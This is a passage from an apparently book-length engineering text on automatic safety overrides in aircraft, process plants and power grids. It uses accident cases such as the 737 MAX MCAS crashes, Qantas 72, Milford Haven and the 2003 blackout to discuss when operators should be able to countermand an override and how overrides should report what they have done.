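A hard limit lets a pilot use the aircraft's full safe performance without having to judge where the limit is. Chesley Sullenberger pulled the stick fully back just before he landed an A320 on the Hudson River in 2009. US accident investigators found that the aircraft's computers allowed him to do so without the risk of a stall.

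Soft limits matter when exceeding the limit is the lesser danger. The Boeing 747 that dived near San Francisco in 1985 experienced about 5 g as its captain pulled out. This was twice its design limit and damaged the tail, but the aircraft landed safely. A hard limit of 2.5 g might have left it too little height to recover. However, a hard limit on banking might have prevented the dive.

Hard limits also depend on accurate measurements. When an Airbus's computers reject their sensor data, they switch to a mode with fewer limits, and the pilots suddenly have to avoid a stall themselves. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The crew stalled the aircraft in this mode, and all 228 people on board died.

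### Qantas Flight 72

The opposite failure occurs when the computers accept bad data. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. One of its three air-data units began to send brief false readings, including an angle of attack of about 50 degrees, which is impossible in level cruise.

The flight computers had a filter for such spikes. After a suspicious reading, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted new data. A second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, and the computers treated it as genuine.

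The flight control computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The captain pulled back on his stick, at first without effect. The aircraft dropped 650 feet, throwing people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling. A second, smaller dive followed within three minutes. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt.

The captain could tell immediately that the aircraft was not stalling, but the hard limit kept him from acting on this quickly. Australian investigators knew of no other case of this failure in about 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. Pilots who could easily exceed the limits might have caused more accidents over the same period, although nobody can measure this directly.

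More sensors don't always prevent errors. On a Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao in 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze in similar positions. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and put the aircraft into a descent of about 4,000 feet. The crew countermanded the computers by switching off air-data units, which removed the hard limits and restored full control. But they had to work out which equipment to disconnect while the aircraft was descending.

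### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had a way to override the automation but did not manage to do so in time. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

*Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes* (Curran, Kennings and Shin, 2024) traces how the MCAS software became more powerful during the development of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to raise the nose when the angle of attack was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The first design was for high speeds. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees.

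Boeing then extended MCAS to low speeds, where it dropped the g-force check. It also raised the tail movement to 2.5 degrees, because the tail has less effect at low speed. MCAS now relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, though the aircraft had two. According to Curran and colleagues, Boeing did not notify the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) of the change. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS.

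In both crashes, the sensor gave readings that were too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots raised it, and MCAS pushed it down again. The pilots could turn the stabiliser back with a hand wheel, which needs 18 turns per degree. Using an interval of 11 seconds between activations, Curran and colleagues calculated how fast they would have to turn it just to keep up:

$$\frac{18 \times 2.5}{11} \approx 4.1 \text{ turns per second}$$

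Nobody can sustain this for long. Pilots had two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's motor, so Curran and colleagues are mistaken when they write that MCAS had no cutoff switch. Pilots also had electric switches on the control wheel that moved the stabiliser much faster than the hand wheel.

The evening before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. A third pilot was in the cockpit, and the crew disconnected the motor with the cutout switches and landed safely. The next day's captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the electric switches but never disconnected the motor. The Ethiopian crew did disconnect it, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel. After they apparently restored the power, MCAS activated again.

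Safety assessments were based on pilots responding within 3 seconds, although FAA handbooks describe reaction times of 4 seconds as common. That one-second difference mattered less than the difficulty of identifying the fault. The false sensor reading also set off a stall warning and conflicting speed displays, and the alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of these aircraft. The pilots could tell that something was wrongly pushing the nose down, but they had to work out the cause amid several alarms that called for a different response.

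### The MCAS redesign and its critics

The FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020 after Boeing redesigned MCAS. The new version compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once per event and can't move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counter by pulling on the control column. A separate monitor blocks faulty commands.

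Curran and colleagues argue that Boeing replaced one fixed priority with another when it revised its MCAS flight-control software. They gave each version a false sensor reading for 20 seconds during a simulated takeoff, and the new version handled it safely. When a simulated pilot kept pulling the nose up towards a stall, the old version recovered the aircraft after it had lost some height, but the new version's single nose-down push was not enough. They add that a common cause could make both sensors give the same wrong reading.

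One proposed version of MCAS uses software called an arbiter to determine whether the sensors are believable. The arbiter estimates the angle of attack separately from the aircraft's motion and from a model of its flight, and discards any sensor reading that doesn't match. If no reading survives, MCAS does nothing and leaves control with the pilot. The estimates also use other sensors, which may be wrong too, so the claim that the arbiter would always detect two faulty sensors that agree is too strong.

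The simulated stall is weak evidence against the redesign. Curran and colleagues rebuilt both versions from public information, and their simulated pilot followed a script. A real pilot would feel the control column shake and has trained to lower the nose. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, also tested the aircraft with MCAS switched off and found it stable. If the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS, a missed activation does little harm but a false one may cause a fatal crash, which is a good reason to let the pilot override the system.

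The concern about two bad sensors has had more influence. A 2022 US law requires Boeing to equip the MAX with an improved angle-of-attack system by deadlines that depend on when regulators certify the largest model.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-documented success is Auto-GCAS, which pulls fighter aircraft out of a dive towards the ground. Fabara, writing for the US Air Force's 412th Test Wing, reports that the Air Force had 34 accidents in which F-16s flew into the ground between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people. Many of these pilots had a working aircraft but had lost consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrated on a target for too long.

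Because a warning doesn't help an unconscious pilot, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* argues that further large reductions in accidents require automatic recovery. The system, Auto-GCAS, uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map, and starts the recovery "at the last instant", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop it. The system then rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g.

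The calculation behind this delay is simple. An aircraft at speed $v$, diving at an angle $\gamma$ and pulling up at $n$ times the force of gravity, loses a height of roughly

$$h = \frac{v^2(1-\cos\gamma)}{(n-1)g}$$

An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second needs about 137 metres of height for a 5 g pull-up. It is descending at 100 metres per second, so the system could wait until about 1.4 seconds before it would hit the ground. A real system must start somewhat earlier to allow for the roll, the time the force takes to build up and errors in the map.

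If the system activated five seconds earlier, the aircraft would be 500 metres higher, where many pilots would still be planning their own recovery. Activating late prevents most nuisance activations, because by then a conscious pilot who intends to recover has normally begun to do so. The developers accordingly ranked doing no harm as the first requirement, not impeding the pilot as the second, and avoiding collisions as the third.

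A pilot who disagrees with the automatic recovery can stop it by holding down a paddle switch on the control stick. This takes almost no effort, but an unconscious pilot can't do it, so the switch is usable mainly by pilots who are able to judge the situation. However, a disoriented pilot who wrongly believes that the aircraft is climbing can also use it.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Some of these saves are hard to dispute, such as the 2016 case in which an F-16 pulled out of a dive over Arizona after its student pilot had passed out. AFRL also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions in F-16s, but this is a developer's estimate of its own product.

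The tally counts saves but not nuisance activations, so designers can't use it to work out the false-trip rate they would want. The test programme flew 103 flights before handing the system over in 2010, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A fault that causes a nuisance activation once in 50 flights on average would have a 12% chance of not appearing in those tests. Air Force Reserve Command also mentions that testers were checking fixes for problems found in the field.

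### When a countermand does more good than harm

The automatic system had better information than the operators at Three Mile Island and Überlingen, but the pilots had better information on the Qantas and 737 MAX flights. In each case, people had to act before anyone could establish which was better informed, so a designer also has to ask whether operators can tell a false override from a genuine one.

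The earlier threshold formula can be extended to answer this. Let $a$ be the share of false overrides that operators countermand, and $b$ the share of genuine ones. If a countermand prevents all the harm from a false trip, allowing countermands reduces the total loss when

$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{L_{\text{miss}}}{L_{\text{false}}}$$

where $p$ is again the probability that the emergency is real. Take the controller with 99 genuine activations and 10,000 false ones, where a missed emergency causes 1,000 times the loss of a false trip. The right-hand side is 9.9. If operators stop half of the false trips and 5% of the genuine ones, they only just do more good than harm.

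For the less sensitive controller, with 90 genuine activations and 1,000 false ones, the figure rises to 90. Operators therefore need to be much better at recognising a more accurate trigger's mistakes, and they get less practice at it.

MCAS is at the other extreme. A missed activation would have caused far less harm than a false one, and genuine activations were rare. The right-hand side is then well below 1, so pilots would have done more good than harm even if they had cancelled every activation. For emergency cooling, the controller should prevail, because running it unnecessarily does little harm compared with a core meltdown.

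Operators can recognise a controller's mistake only if they have evidence that doesn't come from its sensors, such as a visible horizon or a separate gauge. The evidence must also concern the danger itself. The tank level at Three Mile Island was a separate measurement, but it didn't show whether water covered the core.

The table matches these conditions to the four rules.

| Situation | Suitable rule |
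|---|---|
| The operator can check the danger independently and in time, and a false override is dangerous | The operator can cancel at once |
| The operator can check it but may react on impulse | The operator can overpower the override with effort |
| Stopping halfway is dangerous, and the action ends in a safe state | The override finishes, and the operator then resets it |
| The operator can't check in time or may be the threat, and a false override does little harm | The override always wins |

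Some systems don't fit any row of the table well. If an operator can't check the danger and a false override could kill people, no rule about who prevails makes the design safe. The system needs better sensors or a milder automatic action. The designer may also have less freedom than the table suggests, for example where the law requires a stop function.

Who prevails can also depend on whether the controller's data are consistent. An Airbus removes some of its hard limits when its data conflict, and the redesigned MCAS stays off when its two sensors give conflicting readings. This gives the operator control when the controller is most likely to be wrong, but the handover comes without warning. The operator has to know that the limits are gone, just as the Lion Air pilots needed to know that MCAS existed.

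## Telling the operator what has been done

An operator who learns that an override has fired still has to work out what it did and what to do next, and a good report after the override has acted shortens that work. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, warns that people sometimes take much longer to understand a fault and recover control than the designers expected.

### What the report has to contain

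Suppose an override closes the feed valve of an overheating chemical reactor. A lamp marked "TRIP" shows the operator only that some override has acted. The table lists what else the operator needs to know, with an invented example.

| Fact | Example | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| What fired | High-temperature trip, reactor 2, at 14:03:12 | Looking for the fault in the wrong unit |
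| On which reading | Sensors A and B read 181°C and 182°C, sensor C reads 164°C, and the limit is 180°C | Failing to recognise a false trip, or dismissing a genuine one |
| What it did | Closed the feed valve; the position sensor confirms it | Assuming that a command succeeded |
| The state now | Feed off, cooling on, temperature 179°C and falling | Treating the reactor as if it were still running normally |
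| What to do, and what not to do | Keep the cooling on; do not reopen the feed | Undoing the remedy |
| Whether it will act again | The valve stays closed until the operator resets the trip | Being caught out by a second action |

The third row needs a measurement of the result. At Three Mile Island, the light for the relief valve showed only the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. The second row should include the reading from the sensor that disagreed, because a reading of 164°C gives the operator a reason to check the other two sensors before restarting.

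A designer has to write the instruction in the fifth row before anyone knows exactly what else will have gone wrong, so it should cover only what is true after every trip of this kind. "Do not reopen the feed until the temperature is below 120°C" is safe advice in almost any situation, while "restart pump 3" may not be.

### Automation surprises

Research on automation surprises shows why operators need more than a bare notice. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline cockpits in the 1990s, found that even well-trained pilots asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Inagaki gives three causes of these surprises: designers misjudge how people will use the automation, operators do not understand the aim of its actions, or operators assess the situation differently from the assessment on which those actions are based. Inagaki's and Sheridan's examples come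 from normal control, but an emergency override can leave its operator with the same questions.

Near Strasbourg in 1992, the pilot of an Airbus A320 meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. He had not selected the right mode, so the autopilot descended at 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as fast as he intended. The display showed the angle as "3.3" and the rate as "33". The crew did not notice, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

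At Nagoya in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. According to Inagaki, the pilot knew which mode the autopilot was in but did not follow the right procedure to cancel it. He pushed the nose down while the autopilot moved the stabiliser to raise it, until the aircraft stalled and crashed. He had at least part of the fourth fact in the table but lacked the fifth.

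Asiana Flight 214 struck a seawall at San Francisco in 2013. Sheridan recounts that the pilot had selected a mode that unexpectedly started a climb, so he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the automatic throttle to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control the airspeed. Neither of the two pilots nor the observer behind them noticed the change. A pilot who saw the word "HOLD" would still have had to remember what it meant, which a message such as "automatic speed control off" would have made unnecessary.

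Sheridan asks whether some automation is too complex for busy operators, however well they are trained. If so, a simpler design with fewer modes to report will help more than a better message.

### First-out alarms, time stamps and a separate channel

The second fact in the table, the reading that set off the override, is often the hardest to find. When a compressor trips because its oil pressure is low, its speed, flow and outlet pressure all fall within seconds, and each sets off its own alarm. The operator sees four alarms, three of them caused by the trip.

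A first-out alarm shows the operator which signal came first. Its circuit stores the first input to pass its limit and ignores later ones until someone resets it. On a panel with four lamps, for example, the oil-pressure lamp might flash while the other three stay steady. The operator should note which lamp is flashing before resetting the panel, because the reset erases that information.

The first signal does not always indicate the cause. A temperature probe in a thick metal sleeve may lag behind the process by half a minute, so a pressure alarm can come first even though the temperature rose first. A broken sensor can also produce the first signal. A controller that reads its inputs ten times a second cannot put two signals in order if they arrive 20 milliseconds apart.

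Event recorders show the order of events by giving each change of state a time stamp, often to the nearest millisecond. This works only if the recorders' clocks agree. If a relay trips one line half a second before another line fails, and the clocks at the two substations differ by two seconds, the records may show the events in reverse. After the 2003 blackout in North America, investigators spent weeks reconciling such records, and the grid's standards now require the main recorders to keep within 2 milliseconds of universal time.

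The report also needs a channel that still works after the failure it describes. If one computer runs the process and displays the alarms, its failure stops both. A separate channel has its own power supply, its own path to the control room, and a simple display, such as a panel of lamps.

An operator looking at an empty alarm screen cannot tell whether the plant is running normally or the alarm system has failed. A common remedy is a heartbeat, a signal that the alarm system sends at regular intervals. A separate device raises an alarm if the signal stops. The heartbeat has to pass through the same software as a real alarm, because otherwise it may continue after that software has stalled.

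### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and caused a fire. The staff shut down most of the plant but kept one large unit running. A valve in that unit was shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up behind it and overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare. About five hours after the lightning, a pipe broke, and some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

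In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. An operator who spent ten seconds on each alarm would have handled 64, fewer than a quarter. The priority levels were little help in choosing those 64, because the designers had marked 87% of the plant's alarms as high priority.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists several causes of the accident. Excessive alarms made the operators' response less effective, and the screens gave no overview of the process. With fewer alarms, the operators would have had a better chance of noticing that more liquid was entering the unit than leaving it. HSE also blames poor maintenance, a modification that nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

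A trip alone can cause a flood of alarms like this. One remedy is to suppress the alarms that a trip always produces, such as the low-flow alarm after the compressor trip. But suppression can also hide a second fault. Low flow in the compressor's cooling circuit, for example, may be as urgent as it was before the trip. Engineers therefore have to list the expected readings for each trip and keep the alarms for any other readings. The report on the override itself should have a fixed place on the screen, where other alarms cannot push it out of view.

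### The alarm failure at FirstEnergy

FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, relied on a program that gave its control room operators visual and audible indications of events on the grid, according to IT World Canada. On 14 August 2003 the program stopped working, and the operators received no new alarms after 14:14, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). More than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect a failure.

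Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and their relays tripped. The relays acted correctly, but each trip pushed more current onto the remaining lines, and the operators did not know that the first line was out. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* quotes the investigators' finding that the operators "took no action" that might have contained the outage, which left about 50 million people without power. One such action would have been to disconnect some customers around Cleveland.

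People outside the control room had noticed signs of trouble, and some telephoned, but the operators gave more weight to their screens, which looked normal. With a working heartbeat signal at one-minute intervals, the operators would have known by about 14:15 that their screens were out of date, some 50 minutes before the first of the three lines tripped.

The fault was in GE Energy's XA/21 software. According to Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout*, FirstEnergy's spokesman said the fault had never appeared before that day and took weeks of searching through millions of lines of code to find. Testing could easily have missed a fault that rare, which is a reason to monitor the alarm system from outside as well as test it.

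The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* found that FirstEnergy also had no procedures to keep its operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working. NERC points out that no specific procedure required the company to warn the Midwest's grid coordinator that it had lost a critical function. With a warning, the coordinator and the neighbouring utilities could have watched FirstEnergy's lines more closely.

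### China Airlines Flight 006

When a China Airlines flight dived near San Francisco in 1985, all the equipment except one engine was working, and the cockpit displayed all the information the crew needed. NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) makes clear that the crew knew about the engine failure, although people often say the autopilot masked it. What the crew did not notice was how much the autopilot was compensating for the failure.

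With the outer right engine dead, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. A pilot would normally use the rudder against this, but the autopilot could not move it. The autopilot could only turn the control wheel left, by up to 22.9 degrees. The flight recorder shows that the aircraft slowed down.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | 3° left |
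| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | At the limit | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | Captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

The recorder shows that the aircraft was already banked at 64 degrees by the time the captain disconnected the autopilot, although Inagaki describes it as rolling after that. It went on to roll all the way over, with its nose as much as 68 degrees down.

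The NTSB blamed the captain for concentrating on the engine and the airspeed, failing to monitor his instruments and relying too much on the autopilot. The procedure recommended in his training was to disconnect the autopilot when the engine first failed to respond. If he had then flown by hand, he would probably have felt the growing force needed to hold the aircraft level.

Until 10:13:58, the captain's main instrument for judging the aircraft's attitude showed almost nothing unusual. The heading had changed by only about 4 degrees in nearly three minutes. Apart from the airspeed, only the turned wheel showed that control was deteriorating, and pilots did not regularly look at it. A message at 10:13:43 that the autopilot had reached its limit would have come 67 seconds before the captain disconnected it. A message when the wheel reached 20 degrees would have given him another 33 seconds.

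After 10:13:58, the attitude instrument showed the growing bank. The captain missed it for most of a minute because he was watching the airspeed, so he might also have missed a message. He would have been more likely to notice a spoken warning than a line of text.

The case adds a seventh fact to the report for safety controllers that make continuous corrections: how much of their range they have left. A tripped relay doesn't need to report this because it has completed its action. An override that is still steering, braking or balancing something should give this warning early enough for a person to take over.

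### Norman's argument about feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the psychologist Donald Norman (1989) used the same flight to argue that when automation fails, the fault lies in poor feedback to the crew, and that people are wrong to blame too much automation.

Norman concludes that a crew can lose track of events whenever the person or system in control gives no feedback. One of the flights he cites involved no automation. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod because the captain had become incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no answer, which was normal for this captain.

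In the other case, from 1987, an airliner at 35,000 feet was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot compensated for the imbalance without alerting the crew, as the one on the China Airlines flight had. This time, however, the flight engineer remarked that a tank was losing fuel when it should not have been, though he did not know why. His remark led the captain to look around the cockpit, where he noticed the control wheel turned to the right. The crew discovered the leak when the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

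Norman then asks the reader to imagine a captain who hands control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. As the correction grew, the first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more, and wonder aloud why. From the captain's point of view, the flying is automated in both cases, but the autopilot does not report the growing correction.

The thought experiment assumes a talkative first officer, but Norman's own evidence shows that people do not always speak up or act, so replacing a machine with a person does not guarantee good feedback. He cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

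The NTSB's account also suggests that the two explanations overlap. Removing the automation was one way to supply the missing feedback, because the captain would have felt it through the wheel when flying by hand. Norman would accept either less automation or a more capable kind, because he considers the automation of his time to be at an awkward middle level, able to take over the work but unable to show what it is doing.

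He explains convincingly why designers leave feedback out. They finish their task when the device does what the customer asked for, and it can do that without giving the crew feedback. The crew needs feedback only when something unexpected happens, which seldom occurs during acceptance tests. Designers could correct this by including in the specification that the device must report its actions to the crew, and by testing the report along with the action.

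Adding more messages is not enough. In an informal simulator repeat of the fuel leak, the flight engineer again missed the turned wheel, although he had read the incident report. Norman also criticises alarms that sound whenever a single reading passes a fixed limit, because there are too many of them and they are unreliable. He admits that nobody yet knew how to build a machine that would comment on events as naturally as a good colleague. A program to warn of one particular problem, such as an autopilot near its limit, would be easy to write, but it would not help with the next, slightly different one.

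Emergency overrides are easier to report to the operator than Norman's case. A trip happens at a definite moment, for a reason the designers listed in advance, so they can write most of the report before the plant opens.

### How pilots report an avoidance manoeuvre

Aviation has a detailed procedure for reporting actions already taken in response to the collision-avoidance system TCAS. TCAS is not an emergency override, but a manoeuvre it orders puts the air traffic controller in the same position as an operator whose safety system has just acted. The aircraft has left its cleared path without the controller's approval, and any new instruction might send it back into danger.

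International procedures set this order:

1. The pilot follows the TCAS instruction at once, even if it conflicts with the controller's.
2. As soon as the workload permits, the pilot says "TCAS RA" on the radio. RA stands for resolution advisory, the instruction to climb or descend. The pilot reports only manoeuvres that depart from the clearance.
3. The controller acknowledges and stops trying to change the aircraft's path, but may still pass on information about other traffic.
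4. If the controller has already given a conflicting instruction, the pilot replies "Unable, TCAS RA".
5. When the danger has passed, the pilot says "Clear of conflict" and returns to the clearance or asks for a new one. The controller then resumes responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart from others.

The report can be only a few syllables long because everyone has learned in advance what it means. It omits the direction of the manoeuvre and the other aircraft's position because the controller's next step is the same in every case. The fixed phrase covers the first and fifth facts in the table, and "Clear of conflict" covers the last.

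A crew's report of a TCAS command can come too late. Near Überlingen, the Boeing 757's crew made its report 23 seconds after the command and 13 seconds before the collision. TCAS sometimes gives only 15 or 20 seconds' warning, and in those cases a report made after 23 seconds would arrive when the aircraft had already passed each other.

Some reports never get through because the crew is busy, the frequency is occupied or the controller does not take in the words. There is no worldwide count of these missed reports, but an air traffic organisation can make its own count by comparing its radio recordings with the data that aircraft transponders send to radar stations.

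Those data could also inform the controller directly. Many transponders already send details of an active TCAS command to the ground when a suitable radar interrogates them, and some control centres display the message. A radar that turns once every 4 to 12 seconds would collect it after 2 to 6 seconds on average, plus processing time. The controller near Überlingen repeated his instruction seven seconds after TCAS issued its commands. With a 12-second radar, a message would have had at most a 58% chance of reaching his screen before he repeated the instruction, and he would still have had to notice it.

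The automatic message contains more than the spoken one, including whether TCAS told the crew to climb or descend, but it shows only what the system commanded. The Tupolev's crew was descending against a command to climb, so a controller who relied on the message would have misjudged the aircraft's path. A false message could also lead a controller to stop separating two aircraft that still needed it. The rules therefore have to specify whether the controller's responsibility ends when the message appears or only when the pilot speaks or changes course. Each report provides something the other lacks, since the automatic one is quick and the spoken one comes from a person who knows what the crew is doing.

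### Experiments on approval, veto and notification

Researchers have compared some of these arrangements, though seldom in emergencies. Inagaki and Furukawa's simulated car-following study did not test a car that braked first and reported afterwards. It also used computer models as drivers, so it could not show what real people would do after the car had braked.

In 2002, Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper tested twelve people who supervised one, two or four simulated drones. The participants flew the drones manually, approved each of the computer's proposals, or let the computer act unless they objected. The computer's proposals were always right for half of the participants and right 95% of the time for the other half. Participants performed clearly better when they approved each proposal than under either of the other two arrangements. But the task was finding targets, where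 a late approval did much less harm than it would in an overheating reactor.

Operators can approve an automatic action without understanding it. In a 2001 simulator study, Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter found that airline pilots, especially under time pressure, could accept a proposed change to their flight plan without noticing that it conflicted with their own goals. An operator with a few seconds to approve a trip may likewise press the button out of habit.

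A 2014 analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on degrees of automation. More automation improved performance in routine conditions, but people were less aware of the situation and coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. Every automatic override selects actions, so the finding supports giving operators a full report.

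None of these studies compared approval, veto, announcement and report after action in the same emergency, and a study that did would have to be large. Suppose 20% of operators take a harmful next step after a late report and 10% do so after an announcement. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group, or 800 for all four arrangements, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Studies with a dozen or twenty participants can detect only much larger differences. The case for announcing an action as it begins therefore rests mainly on evidence from accidents and on the small burden an announcement adds.

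### When a late report does harm

A late report does harm if the operator acts on the old picture before it arrives. If an operator adjusts the affected equipment at random moments, on average $r$ times a minute, and the report takes $d$ minutes, the probability of at least one adjustment in the meantime is

$$P = 1-e^{-rd}$$

| Delay of the report | One adjustment every 10 minutes | One adjustment every 30 seconds |
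|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.7% | 28% |
| 1 minute | 10% | 86% |
| 10 minutes | 63% | Almost 100% |

Operators make more adjustments when something looks wrong, so an emergency moves them from the middle column towards the last one. A ten-second delay can therefore matter much more during an upset than on a quiet night. Most adjustments are harmless, though, so the designer also has to ask which ones would be dangerous after the override has acted.

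Once an automatic system has braked a train to a standstill, the driver can do little to make things worse. If the brakes stay on until the driver acknowledges the stop, and the signalling system already protects the train from behind, the system can take a minute to report what it did without adding to the danger. The same is true when a small pump trips and a spare takes over. In both cases the equipment stays in a safe state by itself, no one else needs to know immediately, and the override will not hand back control or act again without warning.

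The danger is greatest when the operator mistakes the effect of the override for an ordinary disturbance and corrects it. The temperature in the chemical reactor falls because the override has closed one feed valve, and an operator who does not know this may open another. On a grid, the operator may do nothing, which is just as bad if each lost line has reduced the load that the others can safely carry. There is also danger when someone else is giving commands to the same equipment, as an air traffic controller does, or when the override is close to the limit of what it can correct, as the autopilot was on the China Airlines flight.

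A designer who cannot make the report fast enough for these cases can block the dangerous command instead. After the trip, the controller would block any command to open a feed valve on that reactor and show the operator the reason immediately. The operator needs a deliberate way to override the block, because the trip may have been false. The block also has to cover every control that could undo the remedy, including valves that someone can open by hand.

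## Restarting, reviewing and reporting to the authorities

Blocking the feed valve keeps the chemical reactor tripped. Before restarting the plant, someone has to find out why the override fired and decide whether it is safe to proceed. In many industries, someone also has to tell a regulator.

### Reset and restart

A safety controller should normally hold the tripped state until a person resets it. If the cooling were still broken and the feed valve reopened by itself whenever the temperature fell below the 180°C limit, the reactor would heat up and trip again, perhaps every few minutes, until the valve stuck open or somebody noticed. The process-safety standard IEC 61511 therefore requires the process to stay in its safe state until a reset, unless the plant's safety specification provides otherwise.

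Resetting and restarting should be separate steps. A reset only releases the override's hold on the equipment, and the process starts when the operator gives a further command. European machinery law makes this distinction for emergency stops. Without this separation, someone resetting a tripped conveyor from the control room could start the belt while a colleague was reaching in to clear a jam.

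Staff need to establish the cause of the trip before restarting. Operators who have seen many false trips will tend to assume that this is another, and the override gives them some protection if they are wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the fault is still present, and the override fails once in every 100 times it is needed. The chance that the restart leads to an accident is then 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000.

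That figure assumes the override is working properly. If a failing sensor caused the trip, or if half of the override did not respond, the chance of a second failure could be far higher than 1 in 100. In the worst case, the risk of an accident is the full 5%. The investigation therefore has to cover the override as well as the process, even when the process ended up safe.

Sometimes nobody finds the cause, as with some relay misoperations. A plant needs a rule for these cases in advance, because otherwise staff will make one up while production is stopped. The rule might require a test of the complete override, extra recording equipment and approval from a manager who is not responsible for that day's output.

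Restarting also creates a hazard, because some trips have to be bypassed first. A low-flow trip, for example, would prevent a pump from starting, since there is no flow until the pump runs. Designers can provide a bypass that ends automatically after a minute or two, so nobody has to remember to remove it.

### Automatic reclosing on power lines

Power lines are the main exception to the rule that a person resets the override. After a relay trips an overhead line, an automatic recloser often reconnects it within about a second, before anyone has looked for the cause.

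Utilities accept this because the trip itself usually ends the fault. When lightning strikes a line, it can start an arc from the wire to the tower, and the arc lasts as long as the line supplies current. Opening the breaker cuts off the current, and the air stops conducting within a fraction of a second. Engineers commonly estimate that 70% to 90% of faults on overhead lines are similarly brief.

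Suppose 80% of faults are temporary and a crew needs two hours to inspect a line. Without reclosing, 100 faults would put the line out of service for 200 hours. With reclosing, 80 of the outages last about a second and the total falls to 40 hours. However, the line also reconnects 20 times to a fault that is still there, and the relay has to trip again each time.

Reclosing is unwise where the fault is likely to last or a second short circuit could do serious harm. Utilities generally don't reclose underground cables automatically, since damaged insulation does not repair itself. They also block reclosing while crews work on or near a live line. After bushfires killed 173 people in the Australian state of Victoria in February 2009, a royal commission linked several of the fires to power lines. It recommended disabling automatic reclosing on single-wire rural lines during the six most dangerous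 weeks of each fire season.

The chemical reactor fails the same test, because closing the feed valve stops the heating but does not repair the cooling. A second attempt would probably end like the first.

### Handover after an override

After an override ends, the operator has to run a process they may not have been following. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over after a trip has no such chance to prepare, and the process is in an unusual state.

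Driving experiments suggest that people can take hold of the controls well before they can steer steadily. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers asked to take over from an automated car when there was no emergency did so in about 2 to 26 seconds. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A system that returns control as soon as it detects hands on the wheel may therefore do so half a minute too early.

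Designers have several ways to make the handover easier:

- The override leaves the process in a state that needs no immediate action.
- The automatic system keeps the process steady until the operator explicitly accepts control.
- The operator takes over one task at a time, such as the speed before the steering.
- The override stays ready to act again, in case the operator is unable to take over.

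Auto-GCAS needs the last of these, because it hands the aircraft back to a pilot who may still be unconscious.

Nuclear plants also use written procedures to reduce what the crew has to work out. In a common American procedure, the operators first check that the reactor and turbine have tripped, that the safety equipment has electricity, and whether emergency cooling has started or should have. They can do this without knowing the cause. After Three Mile Island, the industry rewrote its emergency procedures around symptoms, such as low pressure, so that a crew with the wrong diagnosis could still cool the core.

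The first check on that list, whether the reactor has actually tripped, can look like a formality.

### The Salem trip failures

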